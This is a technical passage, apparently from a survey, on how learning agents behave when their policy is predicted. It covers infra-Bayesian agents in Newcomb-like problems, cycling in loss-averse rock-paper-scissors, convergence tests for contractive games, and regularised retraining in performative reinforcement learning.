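When a Bayesian agent makes an observation, it discards the possibilities that the observation rules out. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps their value by adding it to the offset b, so a plan it preferred before the observation doesn't look worse afterwards merely because those possibilities are gone. This can matter in *counterfactual mugging*, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 on heads. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays averages $4,950 a round, but after seeing heads it will want to pay only if it still counts the value of tails. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*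 shows that paying is optimal for an infra-Bayesian agent with a suitable model of the problem.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box holds 1 and the closed box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy c predicts one-boxing with probability p(2c − 1) + 1 − c. The average payoff therefore changes with p at the rate

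10(2c − 1) − 1 = 20c − 11.

One-boxing is the better policy when c is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy both above and below this value, in results averaged over 1,000 episodes. Aryal and colleagues also report that it plays optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, where a value-based learner could settle on the option worth 1.

But the agent in the Newcomb test already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any program that calculated the average payoff of each policy would have made the same choice. The result supports evaluating policies instead of actions, but doesn't show that an agent can discover how a predictor works.

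In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the agent faces the same problem repeatedly, and its model includes the policy that a perfect predictor has predicted. Acting against that prediction counts as a contradiction in the model and incurs no loss. The worst case for each policy is therefore one in which the prediction is correct, so one-boxing has the lower worst-case loss. To keep its regret (the shortfall from the best policy) low, an agent with this model among its hypotheses must converge to one-boxing.

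This reasoning can fail if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. A correct predictor would fill it for an agent with that policy. But if the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent never sees it full, so nothing the agent does can contradict the prediction. The worst case then includes an empty box, and the model no longer favours the policy that is best against a correct predictor.

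Caution also reduces reward in ordinary problems. In another experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave agents two options, one with a 0.3 probability of a reward of 1 and the other with a 0.7 probability. In "risky" worlds, the option that gave the reward more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior probability for being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents below started with such a prior and chose the option with the highest expected value.

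| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that starts at 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that wrongly thought the world was probably safe. But when the world usually was safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. These rewards didn't depend on anyone's prediction of the agent, so none of the experiments combined learning with a predictor that reads the policy. The implementation also handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Its regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so they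 don't guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks.

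## Rock-paper-scissors against one's own prediction

With two actions and an up-to-date prediction, a learner that moves in small steps can't cycle. With three actions it can. Bell and colleagues give a simple example, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which the opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the agent does. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. If the predicted probabilities of rock, paper and scissors are q_R, q_P and q_S, the rewards are

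r(rock) = q_S − 10q_P

r(paper) = q_R − 10q_S

r(scissors) = q_P − 10q_R.

No single action is an equilibrium, because an agent expected to play rock would earn 1 by playing paper. A mixture of two actions is not an equilibrium either, because if the agent mixes rock and paper, for example, paper always earns more than rock. The three actions earn the same reward only when q is uniform, so the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time, which earns −3.

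The even mixture is also the worst policy the agent could have. Since both sides use the same policy, the agent is as likely to win as to lose whenever their choices differ, so a mismatch costs it 4.5 on average. Once predictions have caught up, the payoff is therefore

J = −4.5 × (the probability that the two choices differ).

A mismatch is most likely, with probability ⅔, when the agent plays each action with equal probability. A learner that follows the total gradient makes a mismatch less likely over time. Unless it starts with an exact tie for its most likely action, it ends up always playing one action, so it draws every game and earns 0.

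### Why play spirals outward

Replicator dynamics follow the direct gradient, and near the even mixture they can be solved by hand. Let x_R, x_P and x_S be the small differences between the agent's probabilities and ⅓. Each probability is close to ⅓ and the average reward is flat there, so

dx_R/dt = (x_S − 10x_P)/3,

and the other two equations follow by rotating the letters. The growth rates are

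λ = (9 ± 11√3·i)/6 ≈ 1.5 ± 3.2i.

The imaginary part makes the policy circle the equilibrium about once every 2 units of time. The positive real part multiplies the policy's distance from the equilibrium by about 19 each turn, so even a learner that starts very close is soon far away.

The spiral continues outward toward the boundary. Let F(p) = −⅓ ln(27·p_R·p_P·p_S), which is 0 at the even mixture and grows without limit as any probability nears 0. F changes at the rate J + 3, which is never negative because J is never below −3. An agent that always mixes evenly earns −3 whatever the prediction, so the increase in F equals how much more the learner has earned than an even mixer. F grows forever and the learner gains by failing to converge, whereas in the gift game the same kind of quantity shrank as the learner approached equilibrium.

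Eventually the policy stays close to one action for a long time, then switches to the action that beats it. While the agent almost always plays rock, the probability of paper grows at rate 1 and the probability of scissors shrinks at rate 10. By the time the agent switches to paper, scissors has become so rare that it takes about ten times as long to recover as paper did. Each stay is therefore about ten times as long as the previous one. The agent loses about 2.3 in total reward at each switch, and as switches become rarer, the average reward approaches 0.

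### Simulations with softmax and ε-greedy learners

Bell and colleagues studied two learners that estimate each action's value by its average past reward. One was a softmax learner whose temperature at episode t was 1/log t, and the other was an ε-greedy learner that explored 1 per cent of the time. They show five runs of each. The ε-greedy learners kept switching between actions, and each oscillation took longer than the last.

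An ε-greedy learner abandons its favourite action because another action earns more. While it favours rock, rock earns about −0.05, an occasional paper earns 0.94 and an occasional scissors earns −9.9. The estimate for paper rises until paper becomes the favourite, and then the estimate for scissors starts to rise. Each estimate averages all the rewards for that action since the start, so each change of favourite takes more new evidence than the one before.

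Bell and colleagues conjecture that a softmax learner cannot converge in this game if its temperature falls slowly to zero. They also believe that an ε-greedy learner's action frequencies never settle. They have proved neither claim. (As in Death in Damascus, though, an ε-greedy learner's policy can't converge if its exploration fades but never stops.)

A linear approximation supports the softmax conjecture. For a learner that averages its rewards at a fixed temperature T, the growth rates near the even mixture are (1.5 ± 3.2i)/T − 1, with time measured on a logarithmic scale. The mixture attracts the learner only if T is above 1.5. Any schedule that cools to zero eventually takes T below 1.5, and the schedule in the simulations does so by the second episode. The approximation is not a proof, because it ignores the noise in the rewards and the continued cooling.

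### The Repellor problem

Bell and colleagues did prove non-convergence in a game they built for the purpose, the Repellor problem. It has three actions arranged in a circle. The reward for each action has two parts:

- the predicted probability of the next action in the circle;
- a bonus, paid only when every action has a probability of at least ¼, equal to 8,788 times the action's own probability times the product of (π(a) − ¼) over all three actions.

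When some action's probability is below ¼, only the first part applies. This part resembles a version of rock-paper-scissors in which wins matter more than losses, and learning spirals inward. Near the even mixture, the bonus is about five times the action's own probability. An action that becomes slightly more likely then earns more than the others, so the learner plays it even more often. The replicator growth rates at the even mixture are about 1.5 ± 0.3i, compared with −0.17 ± 0.29i without the bonus.

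The even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy, so a learner that explores forever can't converge to any other policy. The proof rules out the even mixture too by tracking the total gap between the learner's value estimates. As a softmax learner's temperature falls, tiny gaps between estimates produce much larger gaps between action probabilities. The bonus turns these into differences in reward that, on average, widen the gaps between estimates. Random rewards keep the estimates from balancing exactly, so the probability that the gaps shrink to zero is zero.

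This argument doesn't directly apply to loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where the rotation is stronger than the outward push and the total gap between estimates can shrink for part of each cycle.

A learner loses reward by failing to converge in the Repellor problem. Mixing the actions evenly earns about 2.03, the most any policy can earn, while always playing one action earns 0. So an equilibrium can repel a learner even when it is the best policy available.

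### Which long-run frequencies are possible

A learner that keeps switching may still play each action a steady share of the time. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on those shares for learners with a single state whose exploration fades, such as ε-greedy learners. Each condition involves the rewards for actions when the predictor is certain the learner will take a particular action.

1. All actions with a positive long-run share must earn the same when the agent always plays them and the predictor knows it.
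2. If several actions have positive shares, then for each of them some other action must do at least as well while the agent is playing it. Otherwise the agent could stay with it forever.
3. Suppose an action has a share of zero but the agent keeps trying it, almost always while playing the actions with positive shares. Then it must either look no better than one of those actions while the agent is playing that action, or earn less than they do once the agent adopts it.

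In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the first condition rules out any lasting split between them. One-boxing with a long-run frequency of 100 per cent meets all three conditions, because two-boxing looks better while the agent is one-boxing but earns only 5 once the agent adopts it. This is consistent with the learner described earlier, which one-boxes almost all the time although its policy never converges.

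In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo earns 5 and always staying in Damascus earns 0, so again the learner cannot settle on a split between the two. Always staying in Damascus fails the third condition, because Aleppo earns more when the agent is predicted to stay and still earns more once the agent always goes there. If an ε-greedy learner's frequencies settle, it must therefore go to Aleppo essentially every time and earn 5, although the best mixture earns 6.67.

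The conditions are less restrictive in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Every action earns 0 when the predictor expects it, and the action that beats it would earn 1. This rules out a share of 100 per cent for any one action, but not mixtures of actions.

### A test for convergence

Whether learning settles depends largely on how the reward vector r changes when the prediction changes. For any two predictions x and y, consider

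(x − y)·(r(x) − r(y)).

This multiplies the change in each action's predicted probability by the change in its reward, then adds the results. If the total is never positive, the game is called contractive, or monotone, and an action tends to lose reward relative to the others as people come to expect it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, proved that many standard learning rules converge in such games. They studied large populations in which payoffs depend on how common each action is. The same mathematics applies to a single learner whose policy the predictor reads, with the learner's probability of taking each action in place of the share of the population taking it.

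The reason is short. Let p* be an equilibrium and p the current policy. Since p* is a best response when predicted, (p − p*)·r(p*) is at most 0. Adding the inequality from the test gives

(p − p*)·r(p) ≤ 0,

so the equilibrium policy earns at least as much as the current one against the prediction of the current one. Under replicator dynamics, the quantity Σ p*(a)·ln(p*(a)/p(a)), which measures how far p is from p*, changes at exactly the rate on the left. It therefore never rises, and if the test holds strictly it keeps falling until p reaches p*.

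If the total is positive, learning can have two outcomes. When an action is strictly the best one whenever everyone expects it, a learner that already plays it almost always will move closer to always playing it. If several actions have this property, the starting point determines which one the learner settles on. But if each action loses to another as soon as people expect it, the learner never settles on one.

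Changing the value of a draw in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors produces all of these outcomes. If a draw has value b, the total in the test is (4.5 + b) times the squared distance between x and y.

| A draw pays | Sign of the test | Replicator learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than −4.5 | Negative | Converges to even mixing | Even mixing |
| Exactly −4.5 | Zero | Circles at a constant distance, measured by F | All earn the same |
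| Between −4.5 and 1 | Positive | Cycles, with longer and longer stays | Any single action |
| More than 1 | Positive | Settles on one action, which depends on the start | Any single action |

The gift-giver's wish to surprise passes the test because flowers are worth less when the recipient expects them. The trustee's guilt fails it and leads to two stable outcomes, because grabbing is less attractive to her when she is expected to share.

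In an ordinary game between separate players, each player's rewards depend only on what the others do. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that such games can pass the test only with equality, and in that case replicator learners may circle. A game can pass strictly only if a player's rewards depend on that player's own behaviour, as belief-dependent rewards do. Being predicted can therefore help a learner settle. A game that passes strictly also still passes after small changes in the rewards, which is useful when nobody can measure exactly how much someone minds being predictable.

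### Conditions on the learning rule

Convergence depends on how the agent learns as well as on whether the game passes the test. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that gradual versions of best response and softmax converge in every contractive game with smooth payoffs, as do rules that compare pairs of actions and meet an impartiality condition. Softmax converges to a slightly noisy version of the equilibrium. The result for replicator dynamics requires that the game pass the strict version of the test and that every action start with some probability.

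Gradual movement matters. The gift game is strictly contractive, yet a best-response learner that jumps all the way to the better gift alternates forever.

A rule that always moves towards higher rewards can also fail to converge. In an example from Hofbauer and Sandholm, agents switch to actions that earn more than average, but become much less interested in an action when the action it beats is doing well. This rule always moves in a direction that raises reward at the current prediction, yet from many starting points it enters a lasting cycle in standard rock-paper-scissors, which is contractive. To exclude such cases, Hofbauer and Sandholm require the pulls towards the actions to form the gradient of a single function. When the rewards themselves are the gradient of a function, as with two actions, this condition is unnecessary because every reward-raising rule increases that function.

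The predictions must also be current. Suppose a draw pays −9, so that even mixing attracts a replicator learner whose policy the opponent reads. The growth rates are then −1.5 ± 3.2i. If the prediction instead closes the gap to the policy at rate κ, the even mixture is stable only when

κ > 3.2²/1.5 ≈ 6.7.

When the opponent is slower to update its prediction, the learner cycles even though the rewards strictly pass the test. The same kind of lag was harmless in the gift game, where the policy can only move back and forth along a line. With three actions, the policy can rotate, so by the time the prediction catches up, the correction points partly in the wrong direction.

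### When averages converge and policies do not

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game with only one equilibrium in which fictitious play never converges. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) recreates his result in games like rock-paper-scissors. If draws give 0 and the equilibrium mixes all the actions, gradual best response converges to the equilibrium when its expected payoff is at least 0 and moves away from it when the payoff is negative. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium payoff is −3, so gradual best response moves away.

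Suppose the opponent in that game draws its action from the record of the agent's past actions, and the agent best-responds to that record. The agent plays rock until the record is about 90 per cent rock, 9 per cent scissors and 1 per cent paper, at which point paper becomes the better choice. It then plays paper until paper makes up 90 per cent, by which time the record is ten times as long. Each run is ten times as long as the last, so the proportions in the record keep moving around a triangle and never converge.

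The average of a replicator learner's policy follows the same triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) established this link between averaged replicator dynamics and best response in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*.

The outcome changes if the opponent gives recent actions more weight. If the opponent's prediction moves a tenth of the way towards each new action, the agent plays rock for about 22 rounds, then paper for 22, then scissors for 22, and repeats. Its average policy now converges to the even mixture, but its reward per round is close to 0, compared with −3 at equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues prove that, in this class of games, cycling earns close to the value of a draw and so always earns more than the unstable equilibrium.

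The average over the cycle need not match the equilibrium when the game is less symmetrical. In one of their examples, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41, and the averages are about 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37, a difference few experiments could detect. Another example adds a fourth action that has a probability of 85 per cent in equilibrium, but a learner on the cycle stops using it altogether.

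Something similar may have happened with people. Benaïm and colleagues describe a market experiment in which average prices came close to the equilibrium distribution, although the equilibrium was unstable in theory. When the experimenters re-examined their data two years later, they found clear cycles.

### Rewards that are not linear in the prediction

In rock-paper-scissors, each reward is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities. Psychological payoffs are often nonlinear, as when guilt grows with the square of the shortfall. The convergence theorems for contractive games still hold with such payoffs, since Hofbauer and Sandholm allow any smooth payoff function, but the test for whether a game is contractive must then hold for every pair of predictions. In the Repellor problem, the test holds for predictions close together near the edge and fails near the centre, so a local check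 in one region would be misleading about the other.

The theorems of Bell and colleagues on ratifiability and frequencies also allow non-linear rewards.

Results about averages are more fragile. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of two actions' probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. If the policy cycles without any action's probability approaching zero, that ratio stays bounded, so the two actions must have the same average reward over time. When rewards are linear in the prediction, each action's average reward equals its reward at the average prediction, so the average policy is an equilibrium. This is why the average policy converges to even mixing when the reward for a draw is −4.5.

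The last step fails when rewards are not linear. If the reward is q² and q alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the average reward is 0.29, but the reward at the average prediction of 0.5 is 0.25. So actions that earn the same over the cycle can earn different amounts at the average policy. The results of Benaïm and colleagues on cycles also assume linear payoffs.

### Limits on general learning rules

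Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled learning rule is guaranteed to converge to a stable equilibrium, even among games that each have only one. In an uncoupled rule, a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best response and replicator dynamics are both uncoupled.

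In their second example, three players in a circle each choose between two actions and try to differ from the next player. In equilibrium, each player's mixture makes the previous player indifferent between the two actions, so player 1's probability depends only on player 3's payoffs. Small changes in those payoffs can move this probability to any value near ½.

Suppose players 2 and 3 are both at ½. An uncoupled rule must then keep player 1's probability unchanged wherever it is near ½, because player 1 doesn't know player 3's payoffs, and each of these probabilities is the equilibrium for some of those payoffs. Player 1 therefore never corrects their own deviation, and neither do the others. As a result, the growth rates in the linearised dynamics add up to zero, so they can't all be negative, which stability requires.

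Players can get round this by experimenting at random and remembering the last two periods. In a later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found uncoupled procedures of this kind that reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1, if the game has one.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, drop the restriction on what players know about one another's payoffs. They give a two-player game with three actions each in which no continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on current strategies can bring play to equilibrium from every starting point without also creating cycles. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. A continuous rule can't draw the whole space of strategies onto that loop, because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't, so some starting points must end up elsewhere.

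Games with a loop of equilibria are rare, and almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. For games with isolated equilibria, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that works by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight toward it, slowing down as the players' possible gains from switching shrink. But the problem remains for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule has exactly the approximate equilibria as its resting behaviour for any positive tolerance up to about 0.09, and this holds for a region of games around the original one.

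The rule that moves straight toward an equilibrium has to find one first, and no known method does this quickly in all games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that an easily computed rule can converge in every game only if P = PPAD. Most computer scientists doubt that P = PPAD, which would make it computationally easy to find equilibria and to solve a family of related problems.

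These impossibility results apply to any rule meant for all psychological games, because ordinary games are the special case in which beliefs don't affect payoffs. They don't explain the cycle in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. That game has one active player and one isolated equilibrium, the even mixture, which is easy to compute. A learner that knew the rules could move straight to it and stay there, but it would earn −3 in every round, less than it earns by cycling.

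## Retraining a policy while another agent adapts to it

Many agents move through a series of states, unlike the rock-paper-scissors learner, which faced the same choice in every round. The people around these agents also adjust to each new version. For example, a recommender system changes what its users like, and a self-driving car changes how nearby drivers behave. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced a framework for such cases. As in a Newcomblike decision process, deploying a policy π produces an environment with rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π, while the states, the actions and the discount factor γ stay the same.

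The idea comes from supervised learning, where *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studied predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let V(π′, π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π′ in the environment that deploying π brings about. This is the many-state counterpart of u(π, q). A policy π is performatively stable if no policy π′ has a higher V(π′, π) than V(π, π). It is performatively optimal if no policy π′ has a higher V(π′, π′) than V(π, π). In Newcomb's problem, for example, always taking both boxes is stable and always taking one is optimal.

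### When the co-player acts on its prediction

Suppose the environment depends on the policy only because other people correctly predict the policy. Then the environment that π creates is the problem the agent faces when everyone expects π. With one learner, a performatively stable policy is therefore the same as a psychological equilibrium.

Retraining can settle on a policy that isn't a psychological equilibrium if the predictions are wrong. For example, if drivers always expect a car to be more careful than it is, the car's policy may be optimal given how they drive, but their beliefs about it are false. The framework also covers changes that have nothing to do with beliefs, such as a listener whose taste drifts towards whatever the recommender plays.

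The recipient of a gift only holds a prediction, which matters to the giver because she cares about surprising him. A co-player who acts on a prediction affects the agent even if the agent doesn't care what others believe, and can also change what the agent's actions lead to. For example, once other drivers have learned to cut in front of a careful car, the same driving takes it through different traffic, so its old records no longer show which situations it will meet.

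The co-player needn't be rational, but if it best-responds to the policy, then a stable policy and the co-player's response form a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game between them. The performatively optimal policy is then the leader's policy in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader commits to a policy before the other player moves. Perdomo and colleagues pointed this out for loan applicants who adjust their records to suit a bank's model.

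### Retraining step by step

Engineers usually deal with a changed environment by retraining on fresh data. In the simplest version that Mandal and colleagues analyse, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner deploys its current policy.
2. The co-player adapts, which gives new rewards r and transitions P.
3. The learner works out the best policy for r and P as if they were permanent.
4. That policy becomes the next one to deploy.

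The third step does not account for the co-player adapting again. Repeated retraining is therefore a form of best response and follows the direct gradient.

The learner does the third step with occupancy measures. Mandal and colleagues let λ(s, a) be the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, which is the discounted share of time divided by 1 − γ. The total reward is then Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a). An occupancy measure is possible only if the visits to each state match the arrivals there:

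Σ_a λ(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ λ(s′, a) P(s′, a, s),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a leads from s′ to s, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a. To turn λ back into a policy, the learner takes each action in proportion to λ(s, a).

This change of variables helps to prove that a stable policy exists, because the average of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal. If we instead average two optimal policies state by state, the result may not be optimal, because one of them may act badly in a state it never visits, and the averaged policy may visit that state. With occupancy measures, the fixed-point argument for psychological equilibria also works here if the environment responds smoothly.

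### Why retraining needs regularisation

Retraining may never find a stable policy, even when one exists. The total reward is linear in λ, so the best λ usually lies at a corner of the set of possible values, and a tiny change in the rewards can move it to a different corner. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and incurs a loss of x·y, where y is ε times the number it deployed last. The only stable choice is x = 0. But after any positive choice the best next choice is −1, and after −1 it is 1, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

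Mandal and colleagues therefore have the learner maximise

Σ λ(s, a) r(s, a) − (c/2) Σ λ(s, a)²,

where c sets the strength of the regularisation. The penalty rewards the learner for spreading its visits evenly, and it makes the solution move smoothly when the rewards change.

The gift game shows the effect. If the recipient reads the policy and γ is 0, setting the derivative to zero gives

next p = ½ − (p − ½)/c.

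When c is above 1, each deviation from the even mixture is smaller than the last, and the policy converges. When c is below 1, the deviations grow until the gift-giver alternates between always sending flowers and always sending chocolates.

An update that brings any two policies closer by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction, and it leads to the same resting point from every start. For the general case, Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment is not too sensitive to the learner's behaviour:

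‖r_λ − r_λ′‖ ≤ ε_r‖λ − λ′‖ and ‖P_λ − P_λ′‖ ≤ ε_p‖λ − λ′‖.

The bars measure ordinary Euclidean distance. With S states, they prove that retraining converges if

c > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

This is last-iterate convergence, and it is fast. If c is twice the threshold and γ is 0.9, λ is within 0.01 of its stable value after about 30 rounds.

The reasoning is that a change in the environment shifts the solution, but the curvature of the penalty limits that shift, and with enough curvature the limiting effect dominates. Changing transitions complicate the proof because the set of possible occupancy measures then changes between rounds. Mandal and colleagues handle this by working with the dual problem, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint on visits, and then translating the result back into terms of λ.

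### What regularisation costs

The threshold can be very large. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the condition requires c to be almost 2 million, although rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 10 after discounting. At that strength, the learner nearly ignores its rewards and spreads its visits as evenly as the environment allows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and weaker regularisation often works.

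Even moderate regularisation can change where learning settles. Take the trustee with θ = 1, and suppose that the trustor always trusts her and reads her policy. Her advantage from sharing is 10p − 4, so regularised retraining gives

next p = ½ + (10p − 4)/(2c).

This is a contraction when c is above 5. At c = 10, the trustee ends up sharing 60 per cent of the time, whatever her starting policy. But this isn't a psychological equilibrium, because sharing is worth 2 more than grabbing when the trustor expects her to share 60 per cent of the time. Without regularisation, she would have settled on always sharing or always grabbing.

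Mandal and colleagues bound how much the learner could gain by abandoning the regularised policy in the environment that policy produces. The bound is proportional to S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶ and falls to zero as the environment stops responding to the learner's policy. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the co-player's adaptation has little effect on the learner's environment.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the method to problems with very many states, where a modest number of known features determines the rewards and transitions. In the original setting, its result lowers the required regularisation by a factor of about S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³. But the result limits how sensitive the transitions may be, and stronger regularisation can't relax that limit.

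They also bound the sensitivity of a co-player that responds to the learner's policy by softmax. The bound is inversely proportional to the co-player's temperature, so it becomes useless as the co-player approaches exact best response. It also grows exponentially with the number of co-players.

### The grid-world experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining on a small grid where several agents share control of one actor. The first agent, the learner, picks the direction of each move, and the others, the followers, can override it by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary square, 0.02 for some others and 0.5 for a hazard. A follower receives a further penalty of 0.05 whenever it intervenes. The experimenters changed some squares at random on each follower's map, so the followers and the learner rate routes differently.

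After each deployment, the program calculates how each follower values its options given the learner's exact policy. It averages these values across followers and applies softmax to get their joint behaviour. The followers therefore act together as a second agent that sees the policy and responds immediately. The table shows the results for 1,000 rounds with γ = 0.9.

| What the experimenters varied | Retraining settled | Retraining did not settle |
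|---|---|---|
| Followers' temperature T, at c = 1 | When the response was smooth enough | At T = 0.005 |
| Regularisation c, at T = 0.1 | When c was large enough, and faster as c grew | When c was too small |
| Step size, for a learner that takes one gradient step per round | When steps were no larger than about 1/c | When steps were large |

A sharply responding co-player thus has the same effect as the gift-giver's own sharp responses at a low temperature.

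In another test, the learner had to estimate the new environment from sampled runs of its current policy. With more runs, it settled closer to the stable policy. The theory for this case requires the deployed policy to visit, often enough, every state and action that the next policy would use. Otherwise the learner, like a trustor who never trusts, gets too little data to learn what those actions lead to.

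The main metric was how much the occupancy measure changed from one round to the next. This shows whether retraining settled, but not whether the final policy was good. The experiment did not compare that policy with the performatively optimal one, which other methods search for directly.

### When the co-player adapts gradually

People usually change their habits gradually, so *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) makes each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as on the new policy. It limits both effects, so the environment settles if the learner keeps deploying the same policy.

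A learner that retrains every round trains on an environment that is still changing. It can instead keep each policy for k rounds and train only on data from the last round. If the environment reacts only weakly to each new policy, this reduces the regularisation needed, though more is still needed the more strongly the environment depends on its own past. Waiting therefore helps most when the environment changes slowly and any one policy has little effect on it. The learner retrains fewer times but may need more deployments in total.

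Training on only the last round wastes the data from earlier rounds. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed version that uses all k rounds but takes more data from later ones. In their main experiment, k was 3, and the rounds' intended shares of the data were about 30, 33 and 37 per cent.

They tested the methods on a similar grid with one follower, whose behaviour in each round was

w × (softmax response to the new policy) + (1 − w) × (its behaviour in the previous round).

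This is the same setup as the lagged predictor, except that the follower acts on what it has learned. The mixed version settled fastest when w was 0.15 and when it was 0.5. It was also fastest at 0.85 and 0.95, which surprised Rank and colleagues because the follower adapts almost at once at those values, so there is little reason to wait. They attribute this to the larger amount of data in each retraining. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using more data than for waiting.

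All three methods treat the latest environment as permanent. A learner that planned across deployments could choose policies partly for their effect on the follower's later behaviour, as the patient one-boxer does with a lagged predictor. Repeated retraining doesn't do this, so at best it reaches a stable policy.

### Mixtures of policies

The results so far require the environment to respond smoothly. A co-player that switches between two best responses violates this condition, and then there may be no stable policy.

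*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the learner randomise over models. One of its examples has no stable model. The learner predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above ½ and 1 otherwise. If the learner retrains on the latest outcome, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on all past outcomes, its predictions approach ½. A random draw from those predictions is almost stable, meaning that no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better on the outcomes those predictions produced.

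The theorem covers every no-regret learner, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. An equal mixture of all the models such a learner has deployed is stable up to the learner's average regret, however the data respond. The proof is short because low regret and stability are nearly the same condition. Both compare the learner's choices with a fixed alternative on the data those choices produced. No-regret guarantees already allow an opponent to pick each loss after seeing the learner's choice, so the theorem holds even when the data respond erratically.

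In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) asks whether the same holds when transitions change too. A mixture μ is a probability distribution over policies. The learner draws a policy from it at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy, not to the mixture. Randomising between policies therefore hides nothing from the co-player, although a policy that randomises between actions still hides which action the learner will take.

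The global stability gap is the most that a single fixed policy could gain over the mixture in the environments the mixture brings about:

global gap = max over π′ of E[V(π′, π)] − E[V(π, π)],

where E averages over policies π drawn from μ. The deviating policy π′ gets no environment of its own. If μ always picks the same policy, a gap of zero means that this policy is performatively stable.

To define the local gap, let g(s) be the gain from following π′ for one step in state s and π afterwards, in π's environment. A standard identity splits the total gain into these one-step gains:

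V(π′, π) − V(π, π) = Σ (share of time π′ spends in s) × g(s)/(1 − γ).

The local gap replaces the share of time π′ spends in each state with the share π spends there. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that, to a first approximation, no small change would improve it.

Larger changes to a policy might help even when the local gap is zero. Suppose a policy stays out of a room and would ignore the prize inside if it went in. Changing it only to enter gains nothing because it would still ignore the prize, and changing it only to take the prize gains nothing because it never enters. The local gap is therefore zero, although entering and taking the prize would be better.

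### Local stability needs no assumptions

Mandal's learning rule is a version of Hedge, which resembles replicator dynamics in discrete steps. After each deployment, the learner multiplies the probability of action a in state s by

exp(η·w(s)·Q(s, a)),

then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here η is the step size, w(s) is the share of time the policy just spent in s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a there and following the policy afterwards.

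After T rounds with a suitable step size, S states and A actions, the local gap of the equal mixture of all deployed policies is at most

√(S·ln A/(2T))/(1 − γ)².

This holds for every possible response, even a discontinuous one, because Hedge has low regret in each state for any sequence of values. The local gap is the sum of these regrets, weighted by w(s).

The rate is slow. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, where the largest possible total reward is 10, the learner needs about 69,000 deployments to guarantee a local gap of 1. Halving the gap takes four times as many deployments.

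With a single repeated choice, the local and global gaps are the same, so the theorem applies directly to simple psychological games. It also covers the earlier game with no equilibrium, in which the first action is better by 1 when its predicted probability is at most ½ and worse by 1 otherwise. An equal mixture of two policies, one that chooses the first action with probability just below ½ and one with probability just above, has a gap close to zero.

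### The survival chain

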